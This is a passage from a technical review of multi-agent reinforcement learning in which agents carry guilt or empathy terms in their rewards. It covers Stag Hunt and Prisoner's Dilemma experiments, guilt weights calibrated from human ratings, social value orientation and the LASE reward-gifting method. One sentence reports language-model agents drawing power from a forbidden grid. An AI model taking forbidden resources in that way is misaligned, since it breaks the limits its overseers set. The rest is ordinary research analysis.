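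To rule out mutual hare hunting, the guilt term has to change the reply to a hare hunter. Against a hare hunter, hunting hare earns 20 − theta × max(0, φ − 20), and hunting stag earns 0 − theta × max(0, φ − 30). When φ is above 20, stag is better if

$$\theta > \frac{20}{\min(\varphi, 30) - 20}.$$

| Expectation credited to the partner (φ) | Theta needed |
|---|---|
| 20 or less | no theta is enough |
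| 20.1 | above 200 |
| 22.5 | above 8 |
| 25 | above 4 |
| 30 or more | above 2 |

The requirement stops falling at 30 because a hare hunter who expected more than 30 is disappointed whichever choice the agent makes. If both agents meet the condition, mutual stag hunting is the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises.

This calculation holds φ fixed while the agent considers its two options, but in the algorithm φ depends on which option the agent took. The condition is therefore only a guide to what the learners do. It also doesn't explain how φ gets above 20. If *p* and *q* are equal, for example, both must exceed 1/3. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that agents with low initial expectations must raise them during training before guilt can remove the bad equilibrium.

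Their experiment set theta at 200, which meets the condition for any expectation above 20.1 but also makes the penalty far larger than the payoffs. If an agent catches a hare and its partner, who expected 25, gets nothing, the agent's subjective reward is 30 − 200 × 25 = −4,970. A theta of 5 would meet the condition for every expectation above 24, so the experiment tests much stronger guilt than the condition usually requires.

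### Three versions of the Stag Hunt

In the matrix game, Nguyen and colleagues started pairs of agents with different probabilities of hunting stag and checked them after 500 steps. They compared the full agent with one that has the same guilt penalty but never updates *q*. The full agent ended up cooperating from more starting points, and its advantage was clearest when both agents in a pair started with a low probability of hunting stag. Both versions have the same theta, so the comparison shows that tracking the partner's expectations helps an agent cooperate even when it already has a guilt penalty.

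They also ran groups in which agents met at random for 5,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5 for joint stag hunting, 4 for a lone hare hunter, 2 for two hare hunters and 1 for a lone stag hunter. They compared guilt-averse agents with Pavlov agents, which become more likely to hunt stag after a round in which both players acted alike and less likely after a mismatch. Groups of only guilt-averse agents got higher payoffs than groups of only Pavlov agents. In small groups, adding a single guilt-averse agent to Pavlov agents also raised the average payoff. This is the only experiment in the paper that mixes guilt-averse agents with another kind, and it doesn't test whether they can be exploited, because a Pavlov agent follows a fixed rule and doesn't look for ways to profit from its partner.

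The second version takes place on a 4-by-4 grid, where the agents have to learn policies. The stag moves and the hares stay put. Catching the stag takes both agents on its square at the same moment and pays 4 each. An agent that reaches a hare alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0, while two that reach hares simultaneously get 2 each. Four kinds of learner each trained with their own kind:

| Learner | Starting near the stag | Starting near the hares |
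|---|---|---|
| Selfish | did not learn to cooperate | learned very early to catch hares |
| Inequity-averse | learned to cooperate | learned to cooperate, most slowly |
| Guilt-averse, without updating *q* | about as well as inequity-averse | faster than inequity-averse |
| Guilt-averse, full agent | about as well as inequity-averse | fastest |

The success of inequity aversion is surprising, since in the one-shot Stag Hunt mutual hare hunting remains an equilibrium under it and hunting stag alone becomes even less attractive. Timing in the grid may explain the difference. Unlike in the one-shot game, two agents rarely reach hares at exactly the same step, so going for a hare usually puts one of them 3 ahead, and an agent averse to being ahead loses part of that gain. The speeds of the two motives are also hard to compare, because how fast a social term works depends on its weight as well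 as its form.

The third version, Island, has two agents and a beast on a 10-by-10 grid. Killing the beast earns a reward of 300, and collecting a treasure earns 10 for the agent that finds it. The beast fights back, so attacking together is faster and safer. Nguyen and colleagues added their guilt term to EDTI, an existing learner that gets bonuses for exploration. Agents with and without the guilt term began by collecting treasure. The guilt-averse agents discovered joint attacks sooner and reached the beast at about the same time, whereas one of the plain EDTI agents found it well before the other. The guilt term also helped in a larger version with four agents, although each agent then has to track what every other agent believes about everyone.

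The Island results are the weakest evidence that guilt itself helps. An agent counts as cooperative if it attacked the beast at least once in the episode, and the agents receive this information when the episode ends. The guilt term therefore gives them a strong hint about what matters in this environment, which the plain EDTI agents don't get. The beast is worth thirty treasures, so finding it is probably a bigger obstacle than any temptation to leave the other agent to fight alone.

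### Known payoffs, labelled policies and no temptation

The hint in Island comes from two assumptions that the whole method needs. Every agent knows the reward the other agent gets from each combination of cooperative and uncooperative policies, and at the end of each episode it learns which kind of policy each agent followed. Both assumptions are normal in a matrix game. On the small grid, the researchers can label an agent's policy by what the agent caught, with a third label, "unknown", for an agent that caught nothing. In Cleanup, the guilt penalty would depend on how much cleaning the researchers counted as cooperation.

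More recent work weakens the first assumption. Mohamed and colleagues have each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to the behavior it sees in others. This recovers the others' rewards when all agents value the same events equally. Each agent can also use its own estimate of future reward to judge how promising another agent's position is. That estimate might stand in for what the other agent expects, but whether it would work for guilt is untested, because the agents' social terms do not include expectation-based guilt.

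The choice of game limits the results more than either assumption does, because a Stag Hunt has no greed, meaning that no player gains by defecting against a cooperator. A guilt-averse agent that always hunts stag can lose a round to a selfish partner who hunts hare, but that partner gets 30 and would get 40 by hunting stag too, so it has a selfish reason to cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the same partner would have no reason to stop defecting. Nguyen and colleagues' experiments therefore show that guilt can help learners coordinate on an outcome that suits everybody, but they do not show how guilty learners would cope with a partner that profits from their guilt.

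### Guilt in a real Prisoner's Dilemma

An older simulation did include that temptation. Gaudou, Lorini and Mayor (2013), in *Moral Guilt*, used a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a kind of guilt that doesn't involve expectations. An agent feels guilty when the outcome is morally worse than the best one it could have brought about, given the partner's move. They tried two moral standards, one from the economist John Harsanyi, who judged an outcome by the total of everyone's payoffs, and one from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged it by the payoff of whoever is worst off. With *k* for the weight on guilt, the subjective rewards are:

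| Agent's move, partner's move | Game reward | Guilt about the total | Guilt about the worst-off player |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| defect, cooperate | 3 | 3 − *k* | 3 − 2*k* |
| cooperate, defect | 0 | 0 | −*k* |
| defect, defect | 1 | 1 − *k* | 1 |

If guilt depends on the total, an agent cooperates with everyone when *k* is above 1 and always defects when *k* is below 1. If guilt depends on the worst-off player, an agent with *k* above 1/2 cooperates with a known cooperator and defects against a known defector. (The −*k* in the third row is the agent's guilt for letting itself be exploited, since it is then the worst-off player.) Such an agent cooperates when it thinks the probability that its partner will cooperate is above (1 + *k*)/(3*k*), which is 2/3 when *k* is 1 and about 0.37 when *k* is 10.

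Gaudou and colleagues created one agent for each value of *k* from 0 to 10, in steps of 0.1, and paired them at random over 5,000 steps. The agents learned by fictitious play: each remembered how often a given partner had cooperated and made the best reply to that frequency. When guilt depended on the players' total payoff, guilty agents cooperated with guiltless ones and received 0, while the guiltless agents received 3. When guilt depended on the worst-off player's payoff, guilty agents earned more on average than guiltless ones.

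Agents in both versions feel guilty about defecting on a cooperator, but the versions differ in whether the guilt continues once the partner defects. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023) concludes that how guilt responds to the partner also matters in evolving populations. The 2013 agents are much simpler than deep reinforcement learners because they know the payoff table and only have to learn how often a partner cooperates.

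### A guilt weight from human ratings

Few researchers have trained agents with a guilt penalty since 2020, though some recent systems simulate guilt in another way. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) uses a simulated stress hormone to signal guilt in language-model agents that are already trained. Agents that had drawn power from a forbidden grid apologised or offered power to others when the hormone signalled guilt. The agents do not learn from this signal as a reward.

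Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, trained learners with a guilt penalty. They estimated the penalty's weight from human data to try to solve the problem of how to choose it, which is obvious when theta is 200.

The data come from a brain-imaging experiment by Gädeke, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*. Participants chose between a sure amount of money and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for themselves and a partner. In other rounds the partner appeared to choose for both, but an algorithm made those choices. The two people's lottery outcomes were independent, and participants regularly rated their happiness on a 100-point scale. Guilt here means the extra drop in happiness after the partner's bad outcome when the participant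 had chosen the lottery.

Mehta and Shah used records from 40 participants to regress changes in happiness on how often each type of outcome had occurred. They estimated the extra drop at 1.118 points, with a standard error of 7.39 and a one-sided p-value of 0.44. A 95% interval runs from about −13 to 16, so the estimate is compatible with strong guilt, no guilt or the reverse of guilt. They acknowledge this and treat the number as a starting assumption about the size of the penalty.

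The effect is probably real. Gädeke and colleagues found it in the scanner sample of 44 people (p = 0.0045) and in an earlier sample of 40 (p = 0.0004), using standardised ratings and only those that followed lotteries. They never asked participants which emotion they felt, so some of the effect could be empathy or a sense of failure. But a more careful analysis of the same data might well give a much more precise weight.

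A more precise estimate would still have the wrong units. The 1.118 is in happiness points per bad outcome, but the training experiment multiplies it by an amount of money. The estimate is close to 1 only because of the rating scale participants used. The same feelings would have given a weight of about 0.11 on a 10-point scale and about 11 on a 1,000-point scale.

In the training experiment, two agents take turns choosing between a safe payoff and a lottery for both of them. A decider that picks the lottery loses reward equal to the guilt weight times the amount by which the partner's outcome falls below the lottery's average. If the two outcomes lie *d* above and below that average, the partner falls short half the time, so the expected penalty is weight × *d*/2. The guilt term therefore has the same effect as risk aversion, because the decider should take the lottery only if its average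 beats the safe payoff by more than this penalty. For a typical *d* of 15, the required margin is about 8.4 with a weight of 1.118 and 7.5 with a weight of 1.

| Weight | Share of safe choices | Summed return | Gap between the agents' returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 22.7 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 20.4 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 20.1 | 1.78 |
| 1.118 | 0.459 | 18.4 | 1.55 |
| People choosing for two | 0.484 | – | – |

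Mehta and Shah emphasise that the calibrated agents came closest to people. They report that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is 12.8 times smaller at 1.118 than at 1. With only two options, though, this divergence depends only on the shares of safe choices, and when the gap between those shares is small, it grows roughly with the square of the gap. The gap is 0.025 at 1.118 and 0.086 at 1.

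Each row also comes from a single training run with one random seed. The 1,000 evaluation episodes show how that trained pair behaves, but not how much another pair trained with the same weight would differ. Mehta and Shah also did not try weights above 1.118. If safe choices kept rising at the same rate, agents with a weight of about 1.17 would make them as often as people do, and a researcher could find that weight by tuning, without any happiness ratings.

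The human share of safe choices is a poor target for a guilt penalty. In the scanner study, participants took the lottery about as often for two people as for themselves alone (p = 0.82). They felt worse after a bad outcome they had caused, but there is no good evidence that this made them more cautious. In the earlier sample they took somewhat fewer lotteries for two, but Gädeke and colleagues do not consider the evidence for a difference strong. People presumably choose the safe option about half the time because they dislike risk. The selfish agents lack that dislike, so to match the human share, the guilt penalty has to supply all the caution that people show even when nobody else is affected.

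The lottery isn't a social dilemma either. Both players face the same odds and payoffs, so the option with the higher average is better for both, and a selfish agent already chooses it. Adding guilt narrowed the gap between the two agents, because the safe option gives them equal payoffs, but it lowered their summed return from 22.7 to 18.4. The paper doesn't make clear whether this return already includes the penalties, but if it does, adding them back gives about 21.3, still below 22.7. The experiment shows that a larger penalty for a partner's bad luck makes agents play safer, but not whether guilt calibrated on people helps them cooperate. It also gives no reason to prefer a weight of 1.118 to others of a similar size.

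A better calibration would use choices in a game where guilt and self-interest conflict, but the resulting estimate could mix guilt with inequity aversion. *Guilt and Fairness* (Stringhi, 2026) reports a trust experiment in which doubling the first player's initial allocation cut the share of trusting moves from 34.4% to 14.1% and roughly halved prosocial behavior overall. Stringhi had predicted this from inequity aversion, especially the second player's aversion to having less than the first player. A researcher who fitted only a guilt term to such choices might attribute the effects of unequal payoffs to guilt, and agents trained with the resulting weight could behave quite differently from people when the starting allocations changed.

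## Training experiments with empathic weighting of others' returns

Unlike expectation-based guilt, empathic weighting needs only the other agents' rewards, which the environment supplies in most of these experiments. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, any weight high enough to produce cooperation also made the agent exploitable.

### One prosocial player in a Stag Hunt

In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) asked what a designer who controls only one agent can gain by training it to value its partner's reward as well as its own. They compared selfish agents with "prosocial" agents that weight both players' rewards equally (*w* = 1). They avoided higher weights because, with *w* up to 1, an agent gives up reward only when its partner gains more than the agent loses.

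In their matrix game, two hunters get 2 each, a forager gets 1 whatever the other player does, and a lone hunter gets *g*, which they varied. An agent with weight *w* does better by hunting when it thinks the probability that its partner will hunt is above

$$p^* = \frac{1-g}{(2-g)(1+w)}.$$

A prosocial agent therefore needs half as much confidence as a selfish one that its partner will hunt. Suppose *g* is −0.5 and each agent starts out believing that the other hunts with probability 50%. A selfish agent needs 60%, so two selfish agents both forage and become more pessimistic. A prosocial agent needs only 30%, so it hunts. Its selfish partner sees this and becomes more optimistic, while the prosocial agent sees its partner foraging and becomes less optimistic. If both beliefs move at the same rate, the partner's belief reaches 60% when the prosocial agent's has fallen to 40%, and from then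 on both hunt.

The outcome depends on which agent switches first. With *g* at −2, the partner hunts only if it believes the other agent is at least 75% likely to hunt, while the prosocial agent's threshold is 37.5%, so the prosocial agent stops hunting before its partner starts. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the range of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting grows as either player puts more weight on the other's payoff. When they trained pairs of learners on the matrix game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, although neither one nor two guaranteed joint hunting.

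One prosocial agent had less influence in larger groups. In groups of five where one central agent played with each of the others, making the central agent prosocial greatly improved the chance that everyone hunted. When all five played with one another, making one agent prosocial had little effect. In a third game, each player chose an effort level and received a reward that depended on the lowest effort in the group, minus a deduction for its own effort. Even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly in this game. Empathy helps little here because a player who raises its effort while another stays at the minimum loses reward and benefits nobody.

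Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs on small grids and on a version of the video game Pong. Two of the grid games show why one prosocial agent is sometimes enough:

- In their *Harvest* (a different game from the Harvest described earlier), picking a young plant gives 1 point to the picker, while picking a mature plant gives 2 points to both players. A single prosocial agent helped, because agents moving at random often find mature plants, and if one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too.
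- In their *Markov Stag Hunt*, a stag chases the nearest agent. Two agents that step on it together get 5 each, while one that does so alone loses points. A single prosocial agent helped little, because during early exploration the chased agent usually hit the stag alone and learned to avoid it.

As in the guilt experiments, a selfish partner in these games gains by cooperating. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that in games where a player gains by defecting, the partner may exploit the prosocial agent instead. They add that an agent should play selfishly if its partner doesn't adapt.

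### Social value orientation as an angle

In psychology, social value orientation describes how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. Madhushani, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, turn it into a reward with an angle θ:

$$u_i = r_i\cos\theta_i + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta_i,$$

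where $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other agents. An agent at 0° is selfish, one at 45° gives its own reward and the others' average equal weight, and one at 90° ignores its own reward. Negative angles make it competitive.

For angles below 90°, dividing by cos θ turns this into the weighted sum used earlier, with *w* = tan θ/(*n* − 1). In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, fear therefore disappears at 14° and greed at 34°. In a group of five, an angle of 45° gives each of the other players a weight of only 1/4.

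An earlier version works differently. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, compute the angle that describes how rewards are actually divided and penalise its distance from a target θ*:

$$u_i = r_i - k\left|\theta^*_i - \arctan\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right|,$$

with *k* for the weight of the penalty. (They smooth the rewards over time first.) This angle depends only on proportions. If everyone gets 1 or everyone gets 100, it is 45° either way. An agent with a 45° target is therefore closer to an inequity-averse agent than to an empathic one. An agent with a 90° target avoids the penalty entirely by getting nothing itself, as long as the others get something, and has no further incentive to make them better off.

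### Lazy agents

When agents share reward fully, an agent is rewarded for work it didn't do. Suppose three agents with *w* = 1 play Cleanup. One cleans, one eats 100 apples and one stands still, and each receives a subjective reward of 100. The idle agent could perhaps add to that total, but it has trouble learning how because most of its reward doesn't depend on its own actions. Researchers call this the lazy-agent problem.

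In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained agents on the group's total reward in a Stag Hunt where an agent leaves the game after its first catch. Agents that hunted early lost their share of later catches, so they tended to wait until the last few steps and often missed the chance to catch a stag together.

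McKee and colleagues found that when every agent in a population had a 90° target, most agents did the cooperative work and a few collected nearly all the apples, contrary to their own targets.

They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch. In HarvestPatch, apples grow in separate patches, and a patch never recovers once someone eats its last apple. In some populations, all agents had the same target. In the others, each agent's target came from a normal distribution around the mean shown below.

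| Population | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| mixed, mean 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| mixed, mean 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
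| mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform 90° populations had the highest collective return in HarvestPatch, but the median agent got little of it. Overall, mixed populations had a higher median return than uniform ones, at 27.8 versus 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 versus 4.2 in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity prevents extreme specialisation.

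Their comparison doesn't isolate diversity. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the mixed populations that did best also had a different average target from every uniform one. The only comparison at the same average target is at 45°, where the mixed populations did slightly better in HarvestPatch (764 against 666, with a standard deviation of 236 among the mixed ones) and both kinds got almost nothing in Cleanup. Among mixed populations, a wider spread of targets went with somewhat higher median returns in HarvestPatch when the mean was high (p = 0.030), but had no clear effect in Cleanup (p = 0.30). A simpler explanation might be that a target a little below 90° helps because the agent still has to collect some apples itself.

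There is better evidence that the targets change individual behavior. McKee and colleagues followed one successful mixed population in each game for 100 episodes. Agents with higher targets cleaned more and were more likely to leave the last apple of a patch. They also tended to start cleaning while apples were still in view, whereas a short-sighted agent waits until the field is empty.

### Mixed groups in other games

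Madhushani and colleagues extended the work on mixed groups to games modelled on the Stag Hunt and Chicken. Two agents gather "cooperate" and "defect" tokens on a map, and when one hits the other with a beam, the tokens they hold determine their payoffs. The angle at which cooperation becomes dominant follows from their payoff tables:

| Game | T | R | P | S | Cooperation is dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
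| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 34° |
| Chicken | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 63° |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | no angle below 90° |

The Chicken threshold is high because the pair earns 7 when one player defects and only 6 when both cooperate. Even an agent that weights both rewards equally would therefore defect on a cooperator. In the Stag Hunt, a defector gets 2 whatever its partner does, so cooperating with it doesn't raise its reward, and empathy leaves fear unchanged.

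Groups with different angles learned different policies across these games. Madhushani and colleagues then stopped training these agents and trained a selfish agent against them. In the games with several equilibria, the selfish agent learned to adjust to its partner, which in some of those games helped it play with new partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, it learned a single policy for every partner and generalised poorly. A selfish learner has a reason to tell partners apart in that game only if some of them retaliate, and a partner's angle doesn't give it a reason to retaliate.

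### Empathy levels in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, studied empathic weighting using active inference instead of reinforcement learning. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent picks actions that minimise its expected free energy, which is higher when the likely outcomes are worse and when the agent would learn less from them. The study measures how bad an outcome is by the negative of its payoff. An agent with empathy level λ gives weight 1 − λ to its own payoff and λ to its partner's, so *w* = λ/(1 − λ).

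With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and an agent that expects its partner to cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating beats defecting by

$$5\lambda - 1 - p.$$

An agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting at λ = 0.2 if it is certain its partner will defect, and at λ = 0.4 if it is certain its partner will cooperate. These are the one-shot thresholds for *w* in another notation. The agents choose probabilistically, so they sometimes take the worse option when the difference is small.

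Albarracin and colleagues ran pairs of agents with equal empathy for 100 rounds, using 20 random seeds. In one condition, each agent updated a model of its partner's character from the partner's moves, while in the other it predicted the partner with a simpler, fixed method.

| λ | Equivalent *w* | Mutual cooperation, partner model updated | Mutual cooperation, fixed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.195 | 0.015 |
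| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.530 | 0.285 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.991 | 0.997 |

Mutual cooperation in the simulation rises sharply, from 28.5% of rounds at λ = 0.4 to 83% at λ = 0.5, but the formula already implies most of this increase. At λ = 0.5, an agent sure of a cooperative partner gains 0.5 by cooperating and, at the level of randomness used in the simulation, does so 88% of the time. Two such agents would both cooperate in about 78% of rounds. At λ = 0.4, each would cooperate half the time, so both would cooperate in 25% of rounds.

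Where the rise occurs depends on what the agent expects its partner to do. For an agent with λ = 0.2, a partner with λ = 0.7 and the fixed prediction method, the paper reports mutual cooperation in 49% of rounds in one experiment but 1.8% in another. The formula gives about 50% if the agent expects defection and 1.8% if it expects cooperation, so the two experiments probably used different predictions of the partner's behaviour. The agent cooperates more when it expects its partner to defect, much as moderately empathic agents do in the one-shot game.

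The results for unequal partners are clearer. When an agent with λ = 0.6 met a selfish one, the empathic agent cooperated, its partner defected, and the payoff gap was 5 points per round. Against a partner programmed always to defect, the empathic agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but still cooperated, earning 0 per round while the defector earned 5. Better prediction can't help such an agent, because λ is fixed and cooperating is its better reply whatever it predicts. Prediction without empathy did not produce cooperation, since pairs of selfish agents that modelled each other almost always defected.

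Planning further ahead helped only when the partner reciprocated. With λ at 0.3, planning two moves ahead instead of one raised an agent's cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner (which copies the agent's previous move) from 47% to 95%, and its payoff from 2.37 to 2.93 per round. Against an equally empathic partner that planned only one move ahead, planning further ahead slightly reduced cooperation near the threshold, because cooperating now did little to make that partner cooperate later.

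### Combining altruism with fairness

The weighted sum is indifferent to who gets the reward, except through the weights, which is why it allows extreme specialisation. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* addresses this with a utility that falls when returns are unequal. For two agents with positive returns it is

$$u = \left(s R_{\text{own}}^{\rho} + (1-s)R_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

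Here *s* is the weight on the agent's own return and ρ controls fairness. At ρ = 1 the formula is a plain weighted sum, with no concern for equality. The paper's text assigns this role to ρ = 0, which doesn't fit the formula. As ρ falls, the smaller return matters more, and at minus infinity only the smaller return counts. The full version treats negative returns separately.

The best settings in Cleanup were *s* = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With *s* at 0.3, the agent gives its partner's return more than twice the weight of its own. The table compares this utility with the plain sum when the two agents share 100 apples:

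| Own return, partner's return | Plain sum (ρ = 1) | Combined utility (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20, 80 | 62 | 54.9 |
| 0, 100 | 70 | 16.8 |
| 80, 20 | 38 | 31.6 |
| 100, 0 | 30 | 0.2 |

With the plain sum, the agent does best by taking nothing and leaving everything to its partner. Two agents with this preference can't both satisfy it. With the combined utility, the agent still accepts a smaller share than its partner's, but taking nothing is now one of its worst outcomes.

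The utility uses returns, which include future rewards, whereas inequity aversion uses traces of past rewards. An agent that leaves the apples to go and clean therefore gets credit for the apples its partner will eat later.

In the two-agent Cleanup game with the unreliable cleaning beam, pairs with the combined utility had a collective reward of 0.31 per step, compared with 0.18 for pairs trained on the group average. Both agents cleaned regularly in 9 of 10 runs with the combined utility and in none with the group average. Pairs with the combined utility also collected about 1.03 apples per cleaning action, compared with 0.64 for the group average. When the beam always worked, both agents cleaned in only 6 of 10 runs, perhaps because one reliable cleaner can do more of the work alone.

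Varying one coefficient at a time separated the two motives:

- Lowering *s* from 0.9 to 0.1 made the Cleanup pairs clean more. At the lowest values, both the apples and the cleaning became very unequal.
- Lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2 left the total amount of cleaning about the same, but divided the cleaning and the apples more evenly.
- In Harvest, lowering *s* stopped the agents from depleting the apples. Lowering ρ to −1 made no significant difference in a group of five, and even at −10 it only partly solved the problem.

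Altruism therefore determined how much the agents contributed, and fairness determined mainly how they divided the work. In the single-seed Harvest comparison, the collective reward was 0.72 per step, against 0.58 for the group average.

These agents trained only with partners that had the same utility. Because they weight their partner's return so heavily, they would probably tolerate a good deal of free-riding from a selfish partner, and the paper notes that they tend not to punish free riders.

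### Setting the weight partner by partner

A fixed weight on others' rewards counts a free rider's apples as much as a cleaner's. To address this, Kong and colleagues developed LASE, an algorithm in which each agent decides at every step how much of its own reward to give each partner. The agent transfers this reward rather than adding others' rewards to its own, so a gift increases the reward the partner learns from and leaves the group's total unchanged.

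To set the size of the gift to partner *j*, agent *i* compares what happened with what it expected from *j*:

$$g_{ij} = \frac{Q_i(\text{actual actions}) - \text{average of } Q_i \text{ over } j\text{'s possible actions}}{(n-1)(\max Q_i - \min Q_i)}.$$

$Q_i$ is the agent's estimate of its own future game reward, given what everyone did. The average holds the other agents' actions fixed and weights each action of *j* by how likely the agent thought it was. The maximum and minimum also run over *j*'s actions. Negative results count as zero.

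Suppose agent *i* estimates its return at 10 if its partner cleans and 4 if its partner doesn't. If *i* thinks its partner has a 25% chance of cleaning, its average estimated return is 5.5. A partner that cleans receives a share of *i*'s reward equal to (10 − 5.5)/6, or 75%, and one that doesn't clean receives nothing.

Oddly, the formula gives a partner less as it becomes more reliably helpful. If *i* thought its partner had a 90% chance of cleaning, the gift is only 10%. Fully expected cooperation earns no gift, so some defection might persist. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LASE agents settled into cooperating about 93% of the time, while selfish learners ended up defecting.

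To predict a partner's action, the agent estimates the partner's view of the map from its own and computes what it would do with that view. This prediction mostly lets agents cooperate with smaller gifts. Replacing it with equal odds for every action reduced performance only a little, but the gifts grew, for example from 0.346 to 0.457 in Cleanup.

LASE nearly reached the maximum collective reward in a Stag Hunt and in a snowdrift-clearing game that resembles Chicken. In Coins and Cleanup, it beat selfish and inequity-averse learners. Agents trained on the group's total reward did better than LASE in every game except the Stag Hunt.

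In a four-agent Cleanup game, one LASE agent did all the cleaning and earned no game reward, and the other three gave it part of theirs. Kong and colleagues report an equality score of 0.802, against 0.496 for agents trained on the group's total reward. The LASE agents' game rewards alone were still very unequal. The 0.802 must include gifts, because equality can't exceed 0.75 when one of four agents has nothing.

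Two experiments put a LASE agent among different partners in Cleanup. In the first, it gave more to an agent programmed to clean than to one programmed to eat. In the second, its three partners were selfish learners, and one of them learned to clean because of the gifts, so the LASE agent could collect apples. In the same position, an agent trained on the group's total reward did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing. The group reward was about the same in both cases.

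This is better evidence against exploitation than training among identical agents can give, but it depends on the transfer, which changed the selfish learner's own reward and so led it to start cleaning. An agent that only cared less about free riders would have protected itself without giving them a reason to clean.

### What each method must know

| Method | Information about others | Response to a partner that always defects |
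|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, or angle with sine and cosine | their rewards | weight stays the same |
| Target angle | their recent rewards | target stays the same |
| Active inference with fixed λ | their moves and the payoff table | weight stays the same; kept cooperating at λ = 0.6 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | their returns, including later rewards | weights stay the same; untested |
| LASE | their actions, and a way to transfer reward | gifts shrink |

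The reinforcement learners that use others' rewards need them only during training, because the trained policy chooses actions from what the agent observes. This makes the methods practical for a designer who trains all the agents, but not for an agent that has to keep learning among unfamiliar agents, because it would have to estimate their rewards. The combined utility requires the most information, since the agent can't learn from an action until it has all of every agent's later rewards.

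LASE doesn't need others' rewards because it measures only how a partner's actions affect the agent. A partner that happens to help while pursuing its own interest gets the same gift as one that gives up apples to clean. A partner that cleans to help others gets nothing if the cleaning doesn't affect the agent.

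## Empathic agents that must infer what others value

Except for LASE, Kong and colleagues' gifting algorithm, the empathic agents described so far need to know other agents' rewards. An empathic agent without this information has to estimate how well its partner is doing.

Estimating how another agent fares is a separate task from caring about it. Suppose an agent can give up *k* of its own reward to bring about something its partner values at *v*. The agent estimates this value as *v̂* and acts if *w* × *v̂* is greater than *k*, where *w* is how much it cares about its partner. If the agent likes something its partner dislikes, and assumes they have the same tastes, *v̂* is positive while *v* is negative. A higher *w* then makes the agent do more harm, whereas a selfish agent would keep its reward and do none.

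### Swapping places

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built an agent that estimates another's situation by imagining itself in it. Like any Q-learner, the agent learns $Q(x,a)$, an estimate of its own future reward if it takes action $a$ in state $x$. It also learns a second estimate, $Q_{emp}$, which it uses to choose its actions. After each step, it constructs a version of the new state $x'$ in which it and the other agent have swapped places, and moves $Q_{emp}(x,a)$ towards

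$$\sigma\left[r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(x',a')\right] + (1-\sigma)\,\gamma\max_{a'}Q(x'_{swap},a').$$

Here σ is the agent's selfishness. At σ = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning, and at σ = 0 the agent pursues only what it believes to be the other's reward. Both parts use the selfish estimate $Q$, so the agent considers how its next action affects the other but assumes that it will itself act selfishly afterwards. This is enough to avoid a collision, but the agent might miss harm that takes several steps to develop.

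Bussmann and colleagues tested the agent in two small grid worlds. In the first, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. When they collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. The robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays operative, up to 500. The cat is the only danger and leaves the room if harmed, so a selfish robot benefits from harming it. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps, but eventually found ways to survive without harming the cat.

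In the second world, a robot and a randomly moving human collect nine batteries. The first battery each one collects is worth 1, and each later one is worth 0.1 less than the one before. A robot that takes all nine gets 5.4 and leaves the human with nothing, while a five–four split gives them 4.0 and 3.4. Selfish robots hoarded batteries. Rewards were most equal at σ = 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot ended up with fewer batteries than the human.

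Both worlds suit the method because the other agent has something to lose that the robot also values, or at least the researchers assume so, since a cat that walks at random reveals no preferences. The researchers programmed the swap by hand, and it works even when the robot can't see the cat. Neither the cat nor the human learns, so neither could discover how to take advantage of an unselfish robot.

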